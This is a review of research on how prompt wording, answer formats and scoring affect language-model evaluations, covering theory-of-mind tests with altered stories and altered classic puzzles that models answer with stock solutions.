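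*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects the accuracy of Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 models, which are all trained to follow instructions. It compared instructions that the models had seen in training with 319 new ones collected from 36 graduate students who worked on language processing. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions. Alpaca-7B's score fell from 32% to 16% when it had to sort items into several classes, whereas most models lost less than a point on a large multiple-choice test of expert knowledge.

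The researchers also gave Flan-T5 familiar instructions for the wrong task, choosing tasks whose answers had the same form. The model performed better on average with these than with correct instructions it had never seen. A familiar instruction apparently helped partly by triggering the right kind of reply, regardless of what the instruction meant. A low score under a new instruction was therefore weak evidence that these models lacked the tested skill, and they could score high under a familiar instruction without understanding it.

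### Answers in a required form

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and similar formats. Strict formats tended to lower scores on reasoning tasks but sometimes raised scores on classification tasks, perhaps because they limited the model to permitted answers. In one setting, every GPT-3.5 reply put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning.

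Tam and colleagues also found that Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on school mathematics problems when asked for JSON, but 23% when the prompt specified which JSON fields to use. They argue that unreadable replies were not the main cause of such drops in general, and some models gave almost none. But they report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on these problems were unreadable, which probably explains most of its drop.

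Kurt, whose company .txt develops tools for structured output, objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. When Kurt used the same clear prompt for both, Llama-3-8B scored 73% on the last-letter task when only asked for JSON and 77% when software enforced the format. He had a commercial interest in this result, but Dylan Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) reproduced it. Castillo then tested GPT-4o-mini and found that requiring JSON still sometimes lowered its score. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, the model scored 95% when it answered freely and between 80% and 90% with the three ways of producing JSON.

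*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) distinguishes two ways that format requirements can lower scores. Asking for a format makes the model handle the problem and the layout together. Enforcing the format, with software that blocks any word or symbol that would break it, can also steer the model away from what it would have written. When the researchers asked for a format without enforcing it, six models with publicly available weights lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average, while three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost nothing on average. The losses mostly reflect worse answers, because the researchers took care to recover answers from badly formatted replies. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the required format.

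*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three smaller models. Asking for JSON lowered their scores only a little, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 and 25.3 points. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, was also in Lee and colleagues' study, where asking for JSON lowered its score on competition mathematics by 9 points. The newer test used easier school problems, which may leave the model more capacity to handle the format. Room to write out reasoning does seem to matter. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored only 10% on hard mathematics when it had to send its answer straight to a function, because in practice it wrote no reasoning first.

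### When the scorer is too strict

Kurt also rescored answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded on the last-letter task. The model scored 35% with his strict search pattern, 57% when a second language model looked for the answers, and 61% with a few more flexible patterns. The answers were the same each time, so the whole 26-point difference came from how the scorer found them.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that many reports of sensitivity to prompts had this cause. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of the prompt, and scored most of the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard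 deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The rigid method on this test compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. A model that is about to write "The correct answer is C" may give every option a low probability as its next word, and which option gets the highest probability can depend on the layout. Comparing probabilities made grammar tests less demanding, but those tests compared whole sentences.

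For mathematics problems, another remedy is a program that can recognise equivalent expressions, which gave results about as stable as those of the language model judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a fault of evaluation than of the models. Their evidence is good for average scores, but individual answers were less steady. When people marked a sample of the answers by hand, 73% of the questions got the same mark under all twelve prompts, and only 52% did on a set of hard science questions. A model's average can stay the same when the wording changes because it can gain as many questions as it loses. The results also do not show that scoring caused the spreads Sclar and colleagues found, because most of the models in that study had learned only to continue text and might really have chosen different answers.

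### How large the problem is now

Later tests of newer models have produced very different estimates. In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested models on reasoning with rules that have exceptions, where a new argument can overturn an earlier conclusion. Of 11,671 failed answers to tasks that asked for an analysis, only six (about 0.1%) were correct but in the wrong layout, while 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgement. Misunderstanding might explain some of these wrong judgements, because a model that misread a rule would state one even if it reasoned correctly from that misreading.

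Yang and Hou (2026) found a much larger effect in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, which recorded separately whether a reply contained a final answer and whether that answer was right. With replies limited to 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 replies from Qwen models to mathematics problems stopped before giving an answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models. None of the replies to multiple-choice science questions did. A score that counts a missing answer as wrong therefore partly measures how briefly a model writes.

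Yang and Hou then had three language models recheck mathematics answers that a program had marked wrong. The program had put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen, but after the recheck DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. Yang and Hou warn that they did not recheck the two families equally, but apart from the replies that stopped too early, only four of Qwen's failures went unchecked. Even if all four were correct, Qwen would gain less than a point.

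*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 4,473 variants of 100 school mathematics problems. The prompts changed by increasing amounts while the underlying problems stayed the same, and the scorer accepted several answer formats. No model fell below 80% of its original accuracy under paraphrasing or new layouts, however strong the change. The largest loss from either was GPT-4o-mini's 8 points under new layouts, on a score that gave more weight to bigger changes. All four models fell below the 80% threshold when the prompts included conflicting instructions. These failures are ambiguous, because a model that obeys an added command to use the wrong operation may have understood everything it read.

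These findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Deveci and colleagues counted layout errors as a share of failures, on a hard test with a fixed answer template. Yang and Hou set a tight length limit and used problems whose answers a model can write in many equivalent ways, which a simple program may not recognise. Golsefid used problems with single-number answers and a tolerant scorer. Sclar and colleagues used older models, most of which had not been trained to follow instructions.

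Rewording also seems to affect stronger models less. *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, found that rewording hardly changed any model's average score. But weaker models, such as GPT-5.1, got both versions of a problem right noticeably less often than they got one version right, while for GPT-5.5 the difference was less than a point. So wording and format probably have little effect on the scores of strong recent models when the prompt is clear, the model has enough room to answer and the scorer is tolerant. A strict scorer or a short limit on answer length can still change which of two models looks better.

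### The mean, the best and the worst wording

Testers who try several wordings still have to choose what to report. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions under three wordings, and the figures show the percentage answered correctly.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Model B | 74 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 70 |

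Model A has the higher best score, but Model B has the higher mean and the higher worst score.

The best score is the most relevant when testers want to know whether a model has a skill at all, as in a test for dangerous capabilities, where a malicious user can keep rewording a request. But the best of several scores is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is 70% under every wording, and testers try twelve wordings with a fresh set of 100 questions each time, its best score will average about 77%. Testers can avoid this inflation by scoring the chosen wording on separate questions, as mentioned earlier.

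Counting a question as solved if the model gets it right under at least one wording is even riskier. On questions with four options, a model that guesses independently each time will get about 97% of them right at least once across twelve wordings (1 − 0.75¹²).

The worst score shows how badly the model might perform for someone who happens to ask in an unlucky way. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the full range of scores when comparing models, though they accept that a developer who will always use one layout needs to test only that one. *The Wording Effect* (2026) also reports the worst and best accuracy alongside the originally reported figure.

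The mean estimates how well a model would do for someone who picked one of the tested wordings at random, so it depends on which wordings the testers include. If they added a fourth wording on which both models scored as they did on wording 1, Model A would lead on the mean by 75 to 72.5.

All three figures are valid only if the wordings ask for the same thing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of language models used as judges, warns that if two instructions differ in meaning, a model that answers both correctly will look unstable. Testers would create this problem if they reworded the question about March orders as a request for a list, and the worst score would be distorted most.

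## Theory-of-mind tests whose results changed when they were reworded

A fair rewording of a question normally does not change the correct answer. Researchers who test language models for theory of mind have also made small changes to a story that do change the correct answer, to see whether a model follows the story or repeats a familiar one. Since 2023, changes to the stories and questions have overturned several conclusions, both favourable and unfavourable to the models.

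### Forty stories about mistaken beliefs

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that recent language models could pass the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children. Critics found weaknesses in his first set of tasks, so he revised it. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) describes the final set of 40 tasks. Half involve a container with unexpected contents, and half involve something that changes while the main character is away, usually because somebody moves an object. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks, because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data.

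In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model has to complete a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say what the bag is full of. The right answer is "chocolate", because the label has misled her.

A model would also answer "chocolate" if it treated every character as mistaken. Each task therefore included three control stories in which Sam's belief should be true: she looks into the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. Kosinski also wrote a version of each of the four stories with the popcorn and chocolate swapped, making eight in total. Each story had one question about the contents and one about Sam's belief, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task.

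After Kosinski revised the stories and added the controls, the share of tasks GPT-4 solved fell from 95% to 75%, which is about what six-year-olds solve. The share for the older davinci-003 fell from 90% to 20%. The stricter test therefore eliminated the evidence for theory of mind in davinci-003 but left most of the evidence for it in GPT-4.

Requiring 16 correct answers to solve a task exaggerates differences between models. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of its answers right would solve about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶), and one that got 90% right would solve only about 19%. The requirement also makes comparisons with children harsh on the models, because children are usually scored less strictly.

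### A bag that Sam can see through

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to the first version of Kosinski's study with eight altered stories. Four were versions of the Sam's bag story, and four were versions of a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman gave them to GPT-3.5, which Kosinski lists as davinci-003. Each alteration changes what the character should believe, but the model kept giving the answer that fitted the original story.

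| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 94% |
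| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the old place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the old place | 99% |

Some of these failures depended on how Ullman wrote the prompt. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, the model gave popcorn, the right answer for the transparent bag, a probability of 58% and chocolate 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here, which Ullman later traced to an accidental double space in the prompt that made chocolate the more likely answer.

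Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model would succeed. He also suggested that the model might understand beliefs but fail the transparent-bag task because it lacked the concept of transparency, just as underprivileged children had failed an intelligence test because they did not know what a "regatta" was.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) answered the complaint about numbers with up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects, and 83.3% when someone had told the main character about the move. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on them instead of in them. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty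 and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 18.8% on the stories about unexpected contents when the container was transparent.

The models tended strongly to give the answer that would have been right without the alteration. Guessing between the two objects or places would give about 50%, so the longer stories had not simply confused them. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow patterns, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner.

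The same paper also offers a less damning explanation. Companies train newer models to be helpful, so these models may assume that every detail in a request matters, even a false label that the character has no reason to believe. The older davinci-002 scored 66.7% on the transparent containers and 71.4% on the objects on top, where GPT-4 scored zero. This decline fits the explanation but does not prove it.

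### What GPT-4 failed to infer

A reader who knows that Sam's bag is transparent must still infer that she looks at it when she reads the label, and that she recognises popcorn when she sees it. Pi and colleagues stated these steps one at a time to test which ones GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 missed. They gave the models 14 stories with transparent containers and repeated each wording 20 times. In one story, a woman finds a container of ice cream with a misleading label and is delighted, and the model has to say which food she loves.

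| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" container | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| "See-through" container | 18.6% | 20.0% |
| Transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 18.9% | 20.4% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1% | 40.4% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54.3% | 89.6% |

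Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's guess that the models did not understand the concept. Telling the models that the woman looked at the container helped somewhat, whether she looked before or after reading the label. For GPT-4, the largest gain came from saying that she recognised what was inside, and this gain appeared in nearly all the stories.

Besides stating the inference, the last wording puts more words between the label and the question, which might make the label less prominent. To check this, Pi and colleagues changed the ending so that the woman "recognizes what it says", meaning the label. GPT-4 then scored only 27.1%, so a longer story does not explain the gain. This control is imperfect because drawing attention back to the label may itself have lowered the score. Consistent with this, GPT-4 did worse with this ending than when the woman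 merely looked at the container.

Another possibility was that any mention of the woman's mind would prompt the model to take her beliefs into account. Pi and colleagues tested this by saying that she "visualizes what is inside". GPT-4 scored 55.7%, much better than with the original wording but far below 89.6%, so mentioning a mental state apparently helped, though less than mentioning recognition. The researchers could not run either control on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version they had used.

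These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 could only repeat memorised stories, because the reworded stories were no closer to the classic test than the ones it had failed. But someone with a reliable understanding of other people would not need to be told that a woman who looks at ice cream in a clear tub recognises it. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but less than people do. A later section considers whether the sentence about recognition explains the story or gives away the answer.

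The missing inference also cannot explain every failure. GPT-4 had done worse than older models on stories in which a character could not read the label or had written it herself, and those stories do not require the character to see the contents.

### Whether Lisa knew about the curtains

A faux pas is a remark that offends someone because the speaker does not know something. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used stories about such remarks as one of its five tests of theory of mind. GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other four, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about subjects such as lies and misdirection, but it did clearly worse than people on the faux pas test.

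In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the only answer scored as correct is "no". GPT-4 correctly said that Jill would feel hurt, but said it was unclear whether Lisa knew. Almost all of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's errors were of this kind. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker knew.

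Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Failure of inference.** The model cannot work out from the story what the speaker probably knew.
- **Buridan's ass.** The model can think of the right explanation but cannot choose between it and the alternatives, like the donkey in the old puzzle that starves between two equal piles of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism.** The model can tell which explanation is most likely but will not commit itself without firmer evidence.

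To decide between the three explanations, the researchers asked the models whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. A model that could not make the inference should still fail, and one that could not choose should call both answers equally plausible. GPT-4 answered every question correctly, as the third explanation predicts. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it missed the faux pas in about 9% of items.

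GPT-4's original answer was defensible because the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew. People understand "Did Lisa know?" as a request for the most reasonable conclusion, and the scorer assumed this reading without stating it. Strachan and colleagues suggest that training the GPT models not to invent facts made them less likely to go beyond the text.

The new question had a weakness too, because the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know. A model that attributed ignorance to everyone would get full marks. This mattered especially for Meta's LLaMA2-70B, which had done worst on most of the tests but had beaten people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one of its 15 sessions.

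So Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and in the third it gave no clue. They gave the stories to the models and to 900 people. The people and both GPT models changed their answers in the expected directions. LLaMA2 was no more likely to say that the speaker knew when the remark implied it than when there was no clue. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those in which most people found none. Its perfect score therefore seems to have come largely from a bias towards answering that the speaker did not know, which happened to be the answer scored as correct.

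On the original question, LLaMA2 appeared to understand faux pas better than people, and GPT-4 appeared to understand them worse. Two controls showed that both conclusions were wrong. The "more likely" question removed GPT-4's reason for withholding an answer, and the stories with different correct answers revealed LLaMA2's bias.

### How much weight a failure deserves

Ullman had argued that a few failures on altered stories should outweigh many successes on ordinary ones. He compared theory of mind to multiplication. If a machine gets 100 problems like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and call it more than 99% successful. The failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers, because a general method would also work on larger numbers.

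The argument is sound when the harder problem requires only more of the same skill. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they'd lose track of the digits. A failure shows that the method is missing only if someone who knew it would probably have succeeded.

Ullman assumed that people would find his alterations trivial. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving 757 people one altered story of this kind each. The GPT models did badly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that the models still did significantly worse than people. The models' failures therefore still count as evidence against them, but weaker evidence than if people had found the alterations easy.

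Failing an altered story is stronger evidence of memorisation when more people pass it. Suppose a model that has only memorised the usual story always fails the altered one, while a model that understands beliefs fails as often as people do. If 95% of people pass, the first model is 20 times as likely to fail as the second (1 ÷ 0.05). If only half of people pass, it is just twice as likely to fail (1 ÷ 0.5), and a tester who thought both explanations equally probable beforehand should still see a one-in-three chance that the model understands beliefs.

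Ullman is also an author of the 2025 paper, which accepts part of the criticism of his alterations. It argues that altered stories add auxiliary task demands. The transparent bag, for example, requires a reader to know what transparency is, apply it to the scene and combine it with what Sam wants or believes. As models improve, testers have to write more complicated stories to make them fail, and answering these depends more and more on general reasoning. A model can then be "wrong for the wrong reasons", in the paper's words, because it fails at general reasoning rather than theory of mind.

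Hu and colleagues identify another difficulty in turning a scene into text. A child watching puppets can decide what to pay attention to, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. If a story says that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, the reader may think that Sam must rely on the label. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled, which also hints that somebody will be confused.

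They therefore recommend that testers list the extra demands in each story, include controls for them and measure how well people do. They make an exception for products that could hurt someone, because a company may reasonably want its model to cope with every complication, regardless of why it might fail. But if the aim is to find out whether a model has a particular ability, the test should isolate that ability.

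The paper is just as cautious about successes. It warns of "training away", in which a company updates its model on examples that critics have published, and the model then passes those examples without having learned anything more general. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model that solves them may have learned the answers.

### Two stories that newer models still failed

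de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, avoided this problem by writing a new story for each of Ullman's alterations. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini) and Claude with its reasoning switched off. An answer earned full marks if both it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself.

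The reasoning models earned about 91% of the available marks on five of the seven alterations for which De Haan and colleagues give results, while Claude without reasoning earned 70%. Claude answered, for instance, that a man who had put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it would believe it held shoes, but changed its answer when the researchers asked why. The researchers think reasoning mainly helped the models find a solution they were already capable of, which would explain why it made them steadier.

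Every model scored zero on the other two alterations, except that GPT-5 got half marks on the first. In that story, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves. When Adu comes back, he should see it there, so the correct answer to where he will look is "aquarium". In the second story, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase.

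De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room, which people form without effort but a model has to work out from words. In discussing GPT-3.5's earlier failures, *Understanding Large Language Models*, a July 2026 review, similarly proposes that models struggle with transparent bags because they have never seen one. The experiment by Pi and colleagues only partly supports this idea. GPT-4 did no better when they explained that anyone could see inside the container, but did much better when they said that the character recognised what she saw.

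The flower stories are also ambiguous. Neither mentions Adu looking around or seeing the flower, and both end with the statement that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The question is where he will "look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't noticed it yet, since people don't look for something they can already see. In that case he should look in the old place. The timing is unclear too, because Adu's belief as he opens the door may differ from his belief a moment later.

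Ullman's version of the second story included a sentence in which the character looks around the room, but the new version leaves it out. Restoring it might not be enough, because GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer even with that sentence in the story. It also failed the story with transparent containers when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room. These results don't show whether a newer model would do the same.

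Other evidence suggests that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. Claude's reasoning on the suitcase story included the phrase "a classic false belief task", so it may have matched the story to a familiar plot and stopped checking for differences. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Kim and colleagues (2025) on a benchmark that includes characters with true beliefs. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. Some reasoning models evidently answered as if characters were mistaken even when the story gave them no reason to be.

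At least one of the other new items has no single correct answer. Jake, who cannot read, wants to drive to Leiden and comes to a sign that points left for Leiden and right for Amsterdam. The item asks which way he will turn. He could go either way, yet Claude and Grok-3-mini got full marks, DeepSeek R1 got half marks and GPT-5 got none. Another item asks whether it is true or false that Jake is delighted to find a box. DeepSeek R1's reasoning alternated between treating this as a claim to judge and treating it as a fact in the story.

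The new stories therefore give good evidence that reasoning models handle most of Ullman's alterations, because ambiguity would more often lower a model's score than raise it. They give weaker evidence that the models cannot handle the other two. De Haan and colleagues gave these stories only to models, so it is unclear how many people would also have said that Adu would look in the old place. A tester could find out by asking people, and by adding a sentence in which Adu sees the flower.

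### Harder tests and other explanations

By 2026 leading models often passed short false-belief stories but did worse than people on harder benchmarks, with more characters and longer chains of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (April 2026) tested whether reasoning about beliefs was what made these benchmarks hard. It introduced a tool that parses the story and tracks the state of the world for the model, and scores rose substantially. The paper argues that large errors should have remained if reasoning about beliefs had been the main obstacle. It recommends that anyone who designs such a benchmark run this check first.

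Success on the simple stories may not depend on a special understanding of minds either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The representation can be a character's belief or an outdated photograph, which psychologists use in a comparison task for children. The finding leaves open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

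The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a model that predicts a character's beliefs does not always act on those predictions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do so, using games instead of stories. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player, so the player does better by anticipating it. GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game and better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors.

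The prompt changed the conclusion here too. With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points, far less than people. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 27.8, and the difference from people was no longer significant. It also predicted the employer's choices better than chance. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4, but Gemini predicted the employer's choices worse than chance, so its higher score does not show that it understood its opponent.

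## Altered classic puzzles: conditions misread and conditions overruled

Language models often answer an altered classic puzzle as if nothing had changed, much as GPT-4 did with altered false-belief stories. One puzzle in *Misguided Attention* (2024), a collection by a developer known as cpldcpu, adds a single word to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five dead people, and the reader can divert it onto a track where one living person is tied up. A model that pulls the lever to save the five has given the stock answer, which doesn't fit here because the five are already dead.

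A stock answer looks like a misreading, but the model may instead have overruled a condition, which means that it registered the condition and then solved the problem as if the condition were absent or a mistake. A model that misses the word "dead" may reason well about the question it thinks it was asked, but misunderstanding can't excuse the answer of a model that registers that the five people are dead and still tries to save them.

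### Four explanations of a stock answer

A stock answer has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something that testers can look for.

| Explanation | What testers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model did not notice the change | It leaves the change out when it restates the puzzle, and it answers correctly once someone points the change out |
| It noticed the change but took it for a typing error | Its reasoning mentions a mistake in the question, and it answers correctly once someone promises that the wording is deliberate |
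| It understood the change but lost it while reasoning | Its early steps use the new condition and its later steps follow the old solution, so stopping it sooner helps |
| It understood the change, but the new problem was too hard | It also fails a problem with the same logic and an unfamiliar story, and its wrong answers vary |

Of these, difficulty is the simplest to test. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few characters or words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' numbers by 0 or 3. For all to match, the other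 two colours would have to reach zero together, but no two colours start with a difference that is a multiple of 3. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all end up maroon.

The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions. For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same logic as the easy one but a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on these than on the easy versions of the classics. So the models could do much of the reasoning, and they failed partly because the easy versions resembled famous puzzles.

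### Conditions registered and then ignored

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to separate misreading from overruling. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. A language model made the mathematics problems by adding unusual conditions to existing ones, some of them from AIME, an American school competition. A second model and a human annotator checked the results.

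They describe three patterns in the models' reasoning. In "interpretation overload", a model switches between several readings of a plain condition. In "input distrust", it concludes that the question contains a typing or translation error. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence instead. In "partial instruction attention", a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more conspicuous ones. In this last pattern, the model may not always be overruling the conditions it ignores, since it might never have registered them.

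To measure overruling, Jang and colleagues calculate a model's accuracy among only the attempts that registered the conditions. They call this p-pass@1:

p-pass@1 = Σ c_k p_k / Σ p_k

Here c_k is 1 if attempt k gives the right answer, and p_k is 1 if the model registered the conditions in that attempt; otherwise each is 0. The sums run over all attempts. The two models below each made 16 attempts at each of 34 AIME-based problems. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model built on the other model's family. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

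| | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 544 | 544 |
| Registered the conditions | 411 (75.55%) | 445 (81.80%) |
| Registered them and answered correctly | 243 | 219 |
| p-pass@1 | 243 / 411 = 59.12% | 219 / 445 = 49.21% |
| Registered them and answered wrongly | 168 | 226 |
| Did not register them and answered wrongly | 127 | 87 |

QwQ recognized the conditions more often than Qwen2.5 but solved a smaller share of the problems whose conditions it recognized. If the measure of recognition is right, misreading explains at most 127 of Qwen2.5's 295 wrong answers (43%) and 87 of QwQ's 313 (28%).

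The difference between the two models is uncertain because the error ranges around 59.12% and 49.21% overlap. The remaining wrong answers are not all cases of overruling, since a model can register a condition, respect it and then make an algebra mistake. The test for registering a condition is also rough. GPT-4o-mini judged whether anything in the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt resembled a step in the correct solution, so a model that understood the conditions but took a different approach could fail.

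Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem. Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems as samples, and three have wrong keys:

- One asks which real numbers x satisfy (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2. The key includes x = −1, which makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84.
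- Another asks for the least value of a sum in which one number can be anything greater than 1, so there is no least value.

Six samples are too few to show how many of the 84 answer keys are wrong. But a model that correctly rejected x = −1 would be marked wrong and could look as if it had overruled a condition.

Some of the differences are much larger on the altered puzzles, which need little or no mathematics. Qwen3-32B registered the conditions in 84% of attempts with its reasoning mode off and 96% with it on, but the share of those attempts it solved fell from 74% to 38%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's p-pass@1 fell from 80% to 66% when it reasoned, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. Reasoning at length seems to have led some models to overrule the conditions, but it does not always do so.

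Another experiment suggests that Qwen3-32B lost track of conditions as it reasoned. It solved 30% of the altered AIME problems when it could reason freely and 51% when Jang and colleagues cut it off after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. The same limit lowered its score on the original problems from 73% to 29%, so cutting reasoning short does not help in general. Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the models' reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the paragraphs increasingly resembled the original solution as the reasoning went on.

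### Correcting what looks like a slip

Some of the models' answers can reasonably be defended on the grounds that real users make slips, so it is sensible to answer the question they probably meant. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants. In one, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking, and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The answer key gives zero, because the ants all walk the same way. In the classic version, each ant chooses a direction at random, and the answer is 3/4.

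One model said it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and answered 3/4. It plainly overruled a condition, but the sentence needs some repair, because nobody can choose at random when there is only one option. Models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but the best model, OpenAI's o3, solved only 59.7% of the variants, and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Garbled items like the ant puzzle probably account for some of the failures.

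Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the defence directly. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 215 pairs of simple problems in Chinese, 158 in text and 57 with images. Each pair consists of an original problem and a version with a small but crucial change. On the text problems, the change lowered models' scores by an average of 52 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30%.

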